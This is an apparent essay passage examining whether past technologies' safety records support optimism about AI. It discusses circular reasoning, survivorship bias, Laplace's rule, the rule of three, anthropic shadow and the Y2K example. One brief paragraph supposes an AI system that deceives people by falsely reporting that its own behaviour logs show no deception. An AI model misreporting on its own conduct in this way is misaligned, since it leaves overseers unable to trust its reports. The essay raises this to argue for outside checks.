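Ritola illustrates the subjective account with the argument that Jones has never married, so Jones is a bachelor. In one version of the story, a man decides from Jones's appearance that Jones is a bachelor, infers that Jones has never married, and then forgets how he came to think so. When someone later asks why he thinks Jones is a bachelor, he answers that Jones has never married, so his reasoning is circular. In another version, the same argument is good because he learned from the municipal registers that Jones has never married.

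By this criterion, two people who cite the same false alarms can differ in whether they beg the question. One might have checked what became of every invention in an old encyclopedia and found that most did little harm. The other might believe, because he trusts engineers, both that AI is safe and that earlier warnings must have been exaggerated. Both beliefs depend on that trust, so even though he didn't infer one from the other, the history gives him no additional reason to think that AI is safe.

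In another of Ritola's examples, a bank manager asks a loan applicant for a reference, and he says that Mrs Smith will vouch for him. The manager replies that she doesn't know Mrs Smith, and he assures her that Mrs Smith can be trusted. A speaker reasons in the same way if he groups AI with trains rather than airships because he thinks AI is safe, and then gives its likeness to trains as his reason for thinking so.

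Ritola thinks we need both accounts. Some premises can't support some conclusions no matter who is reasoning, and an argument can have this defect even if nobody has ever believed it. P2* can't support the argument's conclusion, because the only way to know that AI turned out to be safe is to know that it is safe. P1 doesn't have this problem, because a historian could in principle establish it from old newspapers and accident records. So Los's version of the argument begs the question on both accounts, while the original version does so only if the speaker's reasons for P1 depend on what he thinks of AI.

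### Track records that depend on what they are meant to prove

An argument from a good record can also be circular in a less obvious way. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines an investigator who collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking or listening, finds that 97 per cent of them were true, and concludes that sense perception is reliable. That conclusion is not among his premises, but he has to use perception to check the beliefs. To find out whether there was a goldfinch outside the window, for example, he has to look, or install a camera and have somebody look at the photographs.

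Alston calls this epistemic circularity, which occurs when people have to rely on the conclusion in practice to find out whether the premises are true. He contrasts it with logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Los's version of the argument is closer to logical circularity, because P2* states outright that AI is safe.

Alston thinks epistemically circular arguments have some value. Many philosophers hold that a person who seems to see a tree, and has no special reason for doubt, is justified in believing there is a tree, even if he hasn't first justified the claim that perception is reliable. If they are right, he can be justified in believing each item in the record and can then infer that his senses are reliable. Such an argument can reassure someone who relies on his senses and wonders whether he has good reason to, but it can't convince someone who really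 doubts perception, because she would doubt every item in the record too.

The safety-record argument differs from Alston's example because we can check its premises without assuming that AI is safe. We can find out whether trains suffocated people by checking on the passengers, and whether saccharin causes cancer in humans by studying people who have eaten it. Somebody who thinks AI is very dangerous can accept the results. The argument does rely on perception, memory and induction, for which Alston thinks there may be no non-circular defence, but so does every argument that AI is dangerous.

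The argument can still be epistemically circular, depending on who judges the past cases. A columnist might claim to have a good instinct for spotting overblown fears and, as proof, list twenty that he once dismissed and now judges to have been overblown. If he uses the same instinct to judge them now, he is bound to find that he was right about all twenty. A regulator could make the opposite mistake by assessing its past warnings with the same cautious assumptions that led it to issue them. It would then find that nearly all of them were justified.

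The columnist and the regulator can avoid circular reasoning more easily than someone testing perception, because they can ask other people to judge the old cases by death rates or medical studies. Any check of human eyesight must at some point rely on human senses. An AI company would need the same kind of outside check if it had an AI system search records of the system's own behaviour for signs of deception. A system willing to deceive people might report finding none, so its report should not reassure anyone who didn't already trust it.

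### The difference between a biased sample and a circular argument

A biased sample and a circular argument are different faults, although Los says that survivorship bias makes the argument beg the question. A reader can tell the two faults apart by asking what the speaker does with the outcomes of past cases.

Someone might list the 100 products that an old trade catalogue advertised as new, find that 85 of them proved harmless, and infer that AI will probably be harmless too. This is ordinary induction rather than circular reasoning, because it relies only on the outcomes of other products. A doctor reasons the same way when she uses the outcomes of earlier patients to tell a new patient what to expect. If the catalogue left out explosives and medicines, the figure of 85 per cent is probably too high for new technologies in general. The argument would then be weak, though a fuller catalogue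 would improve it.

Now suppose that he crosses out the 15 harmful products because he considers them failures, not real technologies. Every product left on his list is harmless, and a more complete catalogue would give the same result. To apply this result to AI, he has to know that AI belongs on the list, which requires knowing that it will be harmless. If he assumes that it belongs there, his argument is circular, and without that assumption the result may not apply to AI.

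Andreessen wrote of "most – all? – new technologies", and LeCun told the Toronto audience that people had made such complaints at every technological or cultural change. Neither said he meant only technologies that had turned out well. Read this way, they make a claim about technologies in general and support it with badly chosen examples. Los replaces their premise with P1* because the examples support only P1*. He is right about the examples, but people can assert more than their evidence supports without assuming their conclusion. The fault he has found is survivorship bias. It would become circularity only if the two men retreated to P1* when challenged and still applied it to AI.

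To find out whether a speaker will retreat to a circular argument, a critic can mention leaded petrol. The speaker may answer that it was a rare exception. He is then still arguing by induction, and the critic can ask him to count the exceptions. Or he may answer that leaded petrol doesn't count because he meant real progress. He is then choosing which technologies count by how they turned out, and the critic can ask how he knows that AI will be real progress.

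Some descriptions are unclear on this point. Andreessen's new technologies "that matter" could be those that attracted a lot of attention when they were new, which certainly include AI. But they could also be those that people came to depend on, and people are less likely to depend on a technology that repeatedly kills its users or others.

### A test for circularity

We can test such an argument by asking whether, without knowing how the new case will turn out, we can establish that it belongs to the class and that the premise is true of the class. The table applies this test to several versions of the argument.

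| Premise about past cases | Can we tell now that AI belongs to the class? | Can we support the premise without knowing how AI turns out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new technologies turn out to be safe | Yes | Yes, by counting other technologies | Ordinary induction |
| Most technologies that people feared turn out to be safe | Yes | Yes, by counting other feared technologies | Ordinary induction |
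| People usually overestimate the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe | No | Yes, almost by definition | Circular if the speaker assumes that AI is safe; otherwise it does not reach AI |
| Most technologies still in use after fifty years are safe | No | Yes, by counting old technologies | Does not reach AI unless the speaker assumes that AI will last |
| Every technology on this list, including AI, is safe | Yes | No | Circular |

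The class of technologies still in use after fifty years shows why the test covers membership in the class as well as the premise. This class isn't defined by safety, since people kept using leaded petrol for decades. But people tend to give up dangerous technologies, so membership is a sign of safety, and we can't yet observe whether AI belongs. A speaker who says that AI is like "the technologies we all use today" may be relying on this class without noticing. Millions of people already use AI, but most of the technologies he has in mind have been in use far longer.

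Passing the test means only that an argument isn't circular. An argument that inferred the safety of all new technologies from three harmless kitchen gadgets would pass, but it would still be very weak.

### Los's argument from airships

A reader of Los's post objected that people had made earlier technologies safe by trying many designs and correcting the faults, and could do the same with AI. Los answered with a mirror image of the argument he was criticizing:

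- Many new technologies are unsafe and impossible to improve step by step, such as airships.
- AI is a new technology.
- So AI is probably unsafe and impossible to improve step by step.

He thinks that, without further arguments, this is about as strong as the original. In his view, a speaker can use the choice of examples to assume whatever he wants to prove without saying so.

The mirror argument passes the test, because we can know that AI is a new technology, and find out how many others were unsafe, without knowing how AI turns out. But showing that "many" were unsafe doesn't show that AI probably is. If 1,000 of 10,000 new technologies were unsafe, that would be many, but the chance that the next one is unsafe would be only 10 per cent. Los needs "most" to get to "probably", and he would then have to show that airships are typical. They aren't even a clear case of something that people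 could not improve, since builders replaced flammable hydrogen with helium.

Los doesn't believe the mirror argument. He offers it to discredit the original, and it does show that a speaker can reach either conclusion by choosing the right examples. But this is a fault in the examples. The two arguments have equal force only until someone makes a fair count of new technologies. If the count found that 80 per cent were safe, the original premise would be true and the mirror premise, with "most" in it, would be false.

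The opposite premise to P1* is that people who call a technology harmless usually underestimate its risks if it turns out to be dangerous. This is as close to true by definition as P1* is, and it would fail the test. A speaker could conclude that people who call AI harmless are underestimating its risks only by assuming that AI will turn out to be dangerous.

### Whether past progress shows that AI is dangerous

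People who warn about AI also argue from history, and critics have called one of their arguments circular too. In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Alex Flint tries to justify concern about AI without assuming that AI systems will have goals or that people will lose control of them. He argues that humans have become much more powerful over the past few thousand years, and that this has greatly increased existential risk. AI is likely to give humans more power quickly, at least for a time, so he argues that by default we should expect it to increase existential risk as well. He leaves any risk from AI out of his description of the historical record "to make sure the argument is non-circular".

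A reader replied that the argument was still circular. Until about 1945, the reader says, nobody thought that technological progress endangered humanity's survival, and they were right. The physicist Michael Faraday made huge progress in the nineteenth century. His work could be said to have increased existential risk, but only because it helped lead to AI much later. Only people who already think that AI is an existential risk would accept Faraday as an example, so the argument can't convince anybody else.

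Flint answered that every existential risk concerns the future, because no existential catastrophe has happened yet. Biological weapons have never caused one, but people still consider them a risk. He added that the danger comes from a badly coordinated humanity having powerful technologies, and that it grows when such a humanity develops the precursors of a weapon as well as when it builds the weapon.

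Flint's argument passes the test if nuclear and biological weapons are enough to support his premise. We can judge whether AI is likely to give people more power without knowing what they will do with it. And someone who has never thought about AI can believe that nuclear weapons have made human extinction more likely.

Sgaravatti's *Petitio Principii* holds that an argument is circular relative to a person's evidence if, given that evidence, she has to be justified in believing the conclusion before she can be justified in believing the premises. Someone who thinks that no existing weapon could wipe out humanity needs a reason other than nuclear weapons to accept that past progress increased existential risk. If her only reason is that past progress led to AI, the argument is circular for her, though not for a listener who thinks nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity.

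The reader's objection is stronger as a complaint about the number of cases. If human power grew for ten thousand years and technology began to threaten human survival only in 1945, power and the threat to survival did not rise together for most of that time. Flint can lengthen the record by counting precursors, but then he risks counting one danger several times. Faraday's discoveries, the steam engine and the chemistry of uranium may all have helped to make the atomic bomb possible, but together they would count as only one case of progress creating a danger.

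The same inventions have also protected people. Flint quotes the objection that most technological developments reduce existential risk because they give people more ways to cope with threats such as a meteor impact. He accepts this benefit, but thinks that more power is on the whole very dangerous because humanity coordinates so badly. To establish this from history, he would have to compare the added danger with the added protection each time human power grew, but his post relies on the overall trend.

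## Turning a clean record into a probability

Suppose a speaker fixed his class of technologies in advance, drew 100 past ones from it fairly, waited long enough to judge them, and found no catastrophes. The share of catastrophes in his sample is zero, but he can't conclude that the next technology carries no risk, just as a surgeon whose first ten patients all survived can't conclude that the operation never kills anyone. Both need a way to turn a record with no disasters into a probability.

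### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He introduces it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated into English in 1902) with an urn that holds two balls, each either black or white. Somebody draws a ball twice, putting it back each time, and gets white both times, so either both balls are white or only one is. Two white draws are certain in the first case and have a chance of 1/4 in the second. If the two cases were equally likely to begin with, their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that a third draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

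The risk from a new technology could have any value between 0 and 1, not just two. Laplace's method is to treat all these values as equally likely at the start, give more weight to those that fit the record better, and take the average. If each technology has a risk p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that n technologies all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the next one also passes is then

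∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. The probability that the next technology causes a catastrophe is what remains, 1/(n + 2). After 100 technologies without a catastrophe, it is 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

We can get the same result without calculus. We draw p at random between 0 and 1, draw another number the same way for each technology, and say that a technology causes a catastrophe if its number is below p. The chance that none of the first 100 causes one is the chance that p is the smallest of 101 random numbers, which is 1 in 101. The chance that none of the first 101 does is likewise 1 in 102. Dividing the second chance by the first gives 101/102, the probability that the next technology causes no catastrophe given that the first 100 didn't.

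Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He took history to be five thousand years long and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. But he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule is for people who know only the count of past cases, so someone who also knows how a technology could or couldn't cause a disaster should use that knowledge too.

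### The rule of three

A cautious person may prefer to ask how large the risk could be without making a clean record surprising. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a simple answer for doctors. If none of n patients had a certain complication, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most 3/n.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the 3 comes from. If the risk is p, the chance that none of n patients has the adverse event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest risk that would still produce a clean record at least one time in twenty, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 cases the rule gives 3 per cent, which is close enough to the exact figure of 2.95. For only 20 cases it gives 15 per cent instead of 14.

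Eypasch and his colleagues wrote about keyhole surgery after surgeons had begun to report that none of their patients had died. They looked at published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon had damaged a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate of such accidents could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare an operation the best choice based on one such series.

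The 3 per cent is an upper limit, not the probability that the next technology will cause a catastrophe. People who confuse the two can reject an improvement. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that had about two serious complications in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4 per cent. It then began checking each tube by X-ray and had no serious complications in 125 insertions. The upper limit for the new procedure is 2.4 per cent, six times the old rate. Quigley and his colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 0.32 per cent for the new procedure and 0.4 per cent for 100 technologies without a catastrophe.

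### What the rules assume about the cases

Earlier technologies can be evidence about a new one even if they have as little in common as a train and a food additive. Laplace warned that past throws are no guide to the next one if we change the coin at each throw, but this is too strong if all the coins come from one bag. After 100 different coins from the bag have each landed heads, we have good reason to think that few coins in it favour tails, and the next one will probably land heads too. Both rules can work in this way for a mixed class of technologies, with p as the average risk. They require exchangeability, which here means that the new technology comes from the same bag. If AI comes from a different bag, neither the 1 per cent nor the 3 per cent applies to it, even if we add 10,000 more coins from the old bag to the record.

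The cases also have to be ones in which a catastrophe was possible. If 80 of the 100 technologies were things like hair clips, which could not have caused a catastrophe, their clean record was guaranteed and is not evidence that AI is safe. If AI belongs with the other 20, the speaker has only 20 clean cases to count. Laplace's rule then gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, and the upper limit is 14 per cent.

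A third difficulty is deciding what counts as one technology. Radio and television could be one technology or two. Freitas-Groff's estimate for earlier inventions rose about eightfold when he grouped similar ones. If the speaker merges his 100 technologies into 10 families, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If he splits each technology into ten products, he has 1,000 clean cases, and the rule gives about 0.1 per cent.

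But part of this difference disappears if he counts the new technology in the same way as the old ones. After 1,000 products without a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the next ten causes one is 10/1,011, or about 1 per cent. So if AI also consists of ten products, splitting technologies into products doesn't lower his estimate. He would be wrong to count every model of car as a separate success but all of AI as one product. Splitting also adds no evidence if a technology's ten products share a design and would all have failed together.

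### How the answer depends on the starting point

Laplace's rule needs a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible values of the risk before anyone looks at the record. His prior treats all values as equally likely, so it puts the chance of a catastrophe from the first technology at one half, which few people believe. The prior hardly matters with a long record of mixed outcomes, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that it matters a great deal when the event has never happened.

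Winkler and his colleagues take their main example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has the reaction. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times that of the old one. Winkler and his colleagues instead start by assuming that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, with only a 5 per cent chance that it is more than five times as risky. After the 167 patients, they estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022 per cent, and they can be 95 per cent sure that the risk is below 0.11 per cent.

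The beta distribution, a convenient prior, can be described as a set of imaginary past cases. Someone who starts as if they had seen *a* catastrophes among *m* technologies, and then sees 100 more technologies without a catastrophe, will put the risk from the next one at *a*/(*m* + 100). The table shows this risk for several values of *a* and *m*.

| Imaginary catastrophes (a) | Imaginary technologies (m) | Risk before the record | Risk after 100 clean cases |
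|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.98% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5.0% |

The first row is Laplace's rule, and the second is the formula Freitas-Groff used. The third row and the last both start at 10 per cent, but one ends about fifty times as high as the other because they represent different degrees of confidence in that starting estimate. Somebody who thinks he has good theoretical reasons for the 10 per cent will revise it less than somebody who was guessing, and we can't tell from the record which of them should have been more confident.

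The radiologists' prior was easy to defend because the new dye did the same job as a dye with a known risk. Nobody has a similar figure for a machine more capable than people. Engineers who assess chemical plants also have to put numbers on disasters that have never happened, and they have no agreed method. According to a blog summary of his 2011 article *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, Raymond Freeman found 13 different ways to estimate such risks.

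A conservative estimate of how often a test gives false alarms can lead people to underestimate a danger. The newborn daughter of one of Winkler's co-authors, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The disorder indicated by the test affects about one baby in 250,000. If her parents had used the rule of three's upper limit for the rate of false positives, they would have put the chance that she was ill at about 2 per cent. With the best estimate of that rate, the chance was about 5 per cent. Anyone who assumes a high rate of false alarms when judging a warning about a new technology can underestimate the danger in the same way.

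### Warnings that gave only a small chance of disaster

One uneventful outcome doesn't refute a warning of a 10 per cent chance of disaster, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain. If ten independent warnings each correctly gave a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance that no disaster followed any of them is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A historian who found this record might wrongly conclude that all ten warnings were mistaken.

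With twenty such warnings, the chance falls to 12 per cent. Laplace did the same calculation for a story passed through twenty witnesses, each with a nine-tenths probability of being right. The probability that the story is true is then less than one in eight.

Ten clean outcomes are still some evidence against warnings of a 10 per cent chance of disaster each time. Suppose a critic says that the chance was only 1 per cent. If he is right, the probability of ten clean outcomes is 90 per cent, which is 2.6 times what it would be if the warnings were right. A listener who had thought the two views equally plausible should now give the critic's view a probability of 72 per cent. After 50 clean outcomes, she should give it more than 99 per cent. As a rough guide, the rule of three implies that it takes about 30 clean outcomes to cast serious doubt on warnings of 10 per cent, and about 300 for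 warnings of 1 per cent.

These figures are correct only if the warnings were independent. If all ten concerned the same danger and would have come true together, the chance of no disaster is 90 per cent, and the critic has learned hardly more from ten warnings than he would from one.

Someone who dismisses every warning can have an excellent record for a long time. *Rock is Strong* discusses Scott Alexander's example of a security guard in a building that robbers almost never visit. The noises he hears keep turning out to be the wind, so he learns to assume that they always are. If he hears one noise a night for ten years and one of them is a burglar, he is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but he fails to stop the only burglar, which is what he was hired to do.

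### Rare extreme harms

A record can also lack catastrophes because the dangerous technologies in it rarely go wrong. A machine that has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 100,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody, kills 1,000 people a year on average. That is a hundred times as many as a machine that kills ten people every year. Yet there is a 61 per cent chance that the first machine will kill no one in its first 50 years, so anyone who compared the two machines' records at that point would probably choose the more dangerous one.

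More data on small accidents helps only if small and large accidents have the same causes. Records of minor collisions may help to predict serious ones, because speed and poor brakes contribute to both. But no amount of collision data would have shown what exhaust gases do to the climate. A company could learn from millions of conversations how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice, and still have little idea whether a later system could help someone make a biological weapon.

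Whether a 1 per cent risk is acceptable depends on the harm. A buyer may accept a 1 per cent chance that a new kettle will break within a year, because the shop will replace it, but would not board an aeroplane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. As a first approximation, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent risk therefore justifies spending up to £100,000 to prevent a loss of £10 million, and up to £100 million to prevent a loss of £10 billion. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the future generations who would never be born.

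Small risks add up over many technologies. If people introduced 100 technologies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would be 37 per cent. Counting past successes can't realistically show that a new technology's risk of causing extinction is below one in a million, because by the rule of three this would take about three million past technologies, all comparable to the new one. Anyone who wants to show this has to argue from what they know about the technology itself, as Laplace said of the sunrise.

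### The safe uncertainty fallacy

If past cases can't give a reliable probability, one response is that nobody knows how AI will turn out. The economist Tyler Cowen takes this position in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Free Press, 2023), a version of an essay first published on his blog in March 2023. He writes that no one at the beginning of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes that would follow. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks people rewriting history would still choose to have the press, but that nobody could have worked that out in advance.

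Cowen concludes that we should respond to predictions of existential risk with "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He distrusts long arguments for doom because destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways a society might hold together, so people who keep arguing become more pessimistic. He writes that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone tries to imagine.

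Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy, as he defines it, is to infer that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He says he can't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, and he tests three possible versions with the example of a hundred-mile-long starship approaching Earth.

The first argument is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume a very low base rate unless we have strong evidence against it. Alexander answers that nobody has a base rate for alien starships, or for AI more intelligent than people. A hundred major inventions without an extinction suggest a rate of about 0 per cent. But in about a dozen cases, he says, human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species that then wiped them out, which suggests a rate of about 100 per cent. Laplace's rule would change these figures to about 1 and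 93 per cent, which are still far apart.

On the second reading, extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1 per cent. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, and inventing more stories can make the probability of extinction as small as we like. The mistake is to count the outcomes without judging how likely each one is. Laplace criticized d'Alembert for the same mistake in calculating the chance of getting heads at least once in two throws of a coin. D'Alembert listed three cases: heads on the first throw, tails then heads, and tails twice. Two of the three include heads, so he made the chance two in three. But the first case is as likely as the other two together, so the correct answer is three in four.

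The third reading is that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander's counterexample is the early statement that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, and it did turn out to spread between humans. He says people without proof still have to make a best guess. He guesses a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and complains that "a distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

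Alexander is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a car can't give 50 per cent each to its being red, blue and green. This rule depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as the list of a hundred futures does. A LessWrong reader, commenting under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, draws the safer conclusion that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

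Cowen expects a great deal of disruption and doesn't claim that everything will be fine. He supports work on alignment (making AI systems do what people want) and has funded some of it. He also anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. In his view, the choice is between kinds of uncertainty, and with AI we at least get something in return. He mentions the benefits of cheaper intelligence, help against other existential risks, and the danger of letting China lead.

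This argument is about what to do, and it doesn't commit the fallacy, because a risky choice can be right if every alternative is worse. But it requires a rough estimate of the risk. Going ahead is much harder to defend if the chance of extinction is 33 per cent than if it is one in 10,000. A country that can't avoid change could also still choose a slower or more careful form. Cowen's agnosticism also counts against his own forecast that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. Only his step from "nobody can foresee this" to "this scenario is unlikely" fits Alexander's description.

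*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) announces the writer's interview, in which he argues that people who worry about AI risk need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. Asking for a better case before accepting a high estimate is reasonable, but the lack of one doesn't mean the estimate should be low.

### Records that only survivors can keep

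We could only ever observe a record with no human extinction in it, because an extinction would leave nobody to read the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who use the past to estimate the risk of catastrophes will therefore underestimate it.

Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the probability that a catastrophe occurs in some past period, and Q is the probability that humans survive it. In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, the catastrophe strikes 500 and leaves observers alive on 50 of them. The 500 planets that were not struck also have observers, so 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9 per cent, have the catastrophe in their past. The general formula for this share is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Observers who took 9 per cent for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody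 could survive the catastrophe, Q is 0, and every observer finds a clean record however large P is.

The "shadow" is the range of events too severe and too recent for any observer to find in their own past. We will never discover, for instance, that an asteroid 100 kilometres across hit the Earth within the last million years, because we wouldn't be here if one had. Ćirković and his colleagues mainly consider natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They say it is generally difficult to learn about man-made dangers from the statistics of the distant past.

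Ćirković and his colleagues discuss one argument about a technology, the particle collider. Some people feared that colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Hut and Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon with far more energy for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and his colleagues object that Q is 0 for such a disaster, so the Earth's survival doesn't show that the risk is low. They accept a different argument by Tegmark and Bostrom, based on the Earth's relatively late formation. If disasters of this kind were common, observers would be more likely to find themselves on a planet that had formed early. This let Tegmark and Bostrom set a low upper limit on the rate without relying on the Earth's own clean record. Observations of asteroids in space can also reduce the bias, because they don't depend on which asteroids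 missed us.

One objection is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose a prisoner knows that a revolver is either empty or has bullets in five of its six chambers, and thinks the two equally likely. His captor spins the cylinder, aims at him and pulls the trigger, and he hears a click. He should conclude that the gun is probably empty, even though he could never have observed the other outcome. A click was certain if the gun was empty and had a one in six chance if it was loaded, so the probability that it is empty rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

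The table compares the 1,000 planets in the example with 1,000 others where the catastrophe has only a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

| What happened | Planets if P is 50% | Planets if P is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 950 |
| Catastrophe, with observers left | 50 | 5 |
| Catastrophe, with no observers left | 450 | 45 |

If we have a clean record and had thought the two values of P equally likely, the probability that P is 5 per cent depends on which planets we count. Among planets that still have observers, 99.5 per cent have a clean record where P is 5 per cent and 91 per cent where P is higher. Our record therefore hardly favours either value, and the probability rises only to 52 per cent. If we also count the planets that lost their observers, the shares with a clean record are 95 and 50 per cent, and the probability rises to 66 per cent. The model's formula is correct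 either way. The disagreement is about whether we may take our own existence for granted or should count it as something that a dangerous world made less likely.

A defender of the shadow can say that the prisoner's case is different because he was alive before his captor pulled the trigger, whereas we did not exist when our ancestors faced the risk of an asteroid. Philosophers disagree about how to treat this kind of evidence, and the answer affects estimates for the distant past. For recent technologies, however, the prisoner's case seems the better comparison. People who were adults when the first nuclear weapons exploded could wonder whether humanity would survive the next 50 years, and some lived to see that it had. It would be strange if they could count this as evidence but their grandchildren, who have read the same history, could not.

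If the grandson may also count 100 technologies without an extinction as evidence, the earlier rules still apply, and Laplace's prior gives about a 1 per cent chance that the next technology causes one. If he may not, his estimate stays at the 50 per cent that the same prior gives before any evidence. In either case he can use the record of explosions, poisonings and other disasters that leave plenty of witnesses, because the anthropic shadow doesn't affect it.

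## Asking why earlier technologies turned out safe

If nobody has drowned in a swimming pool for twenty years, the water may be only knee-deep, or a good lifeguard may have been on duty. Shallow water will protect swimmers next year too, but if the lifeguard kept them safe and the owner has just dismissed him, they can no longer rely on the twenty-year record. A base rate applies to a new case only if whatever produced it still operates. Laplace's rule and the rule of three don't account for such a change, because they use only the number of clean cases.

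### Three causes of a good record

A technology can have a good safety record for at least three reasons:

1. It was harmless from the start.
2. It did harm at first, and people corrected it.
3. It could have done harm, but warnings and rules prevented it.

Trains never suffocated anyone by going fast, because passengers can breathe at any speed a train can reach, so engineers had nothing to correct. But electric lighting, which Andreessen includes among the technologies that set off a panic, did pose a danger. In the late nineteenth century, a series of fatal accidents with New York's overhead wires led the public to demand that companies bury the wires.

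The ozone layer is mostly an example of prevention. Scientists had predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), measurements showed in 1985 that this was happening around Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. Some damage had already happened, but governments acted before the worst of it.

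The same safety record can support different predictions about a new technology, depending on why the earlier ones turned out safe. Suppose 90 of 100 past technologies turned out safe. Fifty were harmless from the start, people corrected 25 after early failures, and rules prevented harm from the other 15. A new technology drawn from the same pool has a 90 per cent chance of turning out safe if people can still correct and regulate as they did before. If its early failures would be too severe to correct, the chance falls to 65 per cent. If nobody regulates it in advance either, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

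People who cite past technologies to oppose rules for AI therefore need to show that rules did little to produce the good safety record. Otherwise they are making the same mistake as a councillor who wants to close the waterworks because nobody in town has caught cholera for a century, even though the waterworks helped prevent it.

### The year-2000 problem

The PJ Media columnist who compared AI to a list of old fears included Y2K, the fault that people expected to disrupt computers on 1 January 2000. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and calculate that a customer born in 1965 was minus 65 years old. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail, and some expected planes to fall out of the sky or nuclear missiles to launch themselves, but very little went wrong.

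By then programmers had been repairing the fault for more than a decade, mostly before the public had heard of it. Governments spent billions on the work. The UN-supported International Y2K Cooperation Center tracked countries' preparations and shared methods that worked. The United States and Russia cooperated to stop a fault in either country's early-warning system from causing an accidental nuclear launch.

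The programmers had warned that computers would fail unless someone repaired them. A mechanic who says your brakes will fail unless you replace them isn't wrong if you replace them and get home safely. The programmers' warning wasn't a false alarm either, because the faulty date calculations existed until people removed them.

However, the quiet New Year is what we would expect whether the repairs worked or the fault had never been serious, so it doesn't prove that the warning was right. Tests of the programs are better evidence. If a programmer set a computer's clock forward and the payroll program crashed, the warning about that program was true, whatever happened on 1 January. Comparing organizations that made many repairs with similar ones that made few would also help. If both had equally little trouble, much of the work was probably unnecessary.

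The more extreme predictions need separate evidence, because a payroll failure doesn't show that missiles would have launched by accident. The date of a warning also matters. Well before the end of 1999, governments were fairly confident that there would be no disaster, but many people were still afraid. They were overestimating the remaining risk, even if programmers had not overestimated the risk when they raised the alarm years earlier.

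Treating prevented harms as false alarms can distort a count of false warnings. Suppose that 5 of 20 warnings were groundless, and that people heeded 10 of the real ones in time and ignored the other 5 real ones. Someone who calls a warning false whenever no harm follows will conclude that 15 of the 20 were false, when only 5 were. If people had heeded all the real warnings in time, this method would make all 20 look false.

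The opposite mistake is to credit precautions with every good outcome. Villagers who ring church bells to drive away hail can point to many summers without hail, even though the bells have no effect on it. Anyone who says that a precaution prevented a disaster has to explain how the precaution worked and show that the disaster was a real danger.

Y2K is a poor guide to how well people will deal with AI. Programmers knew what the fault was, how to repair it and when it would take effect. Nobody knows whether or when an AI system might become impossible to control, and researchers have not agreed on how to make sure a system more capable than people does what people want.

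### Whether existing rules will make AI safe

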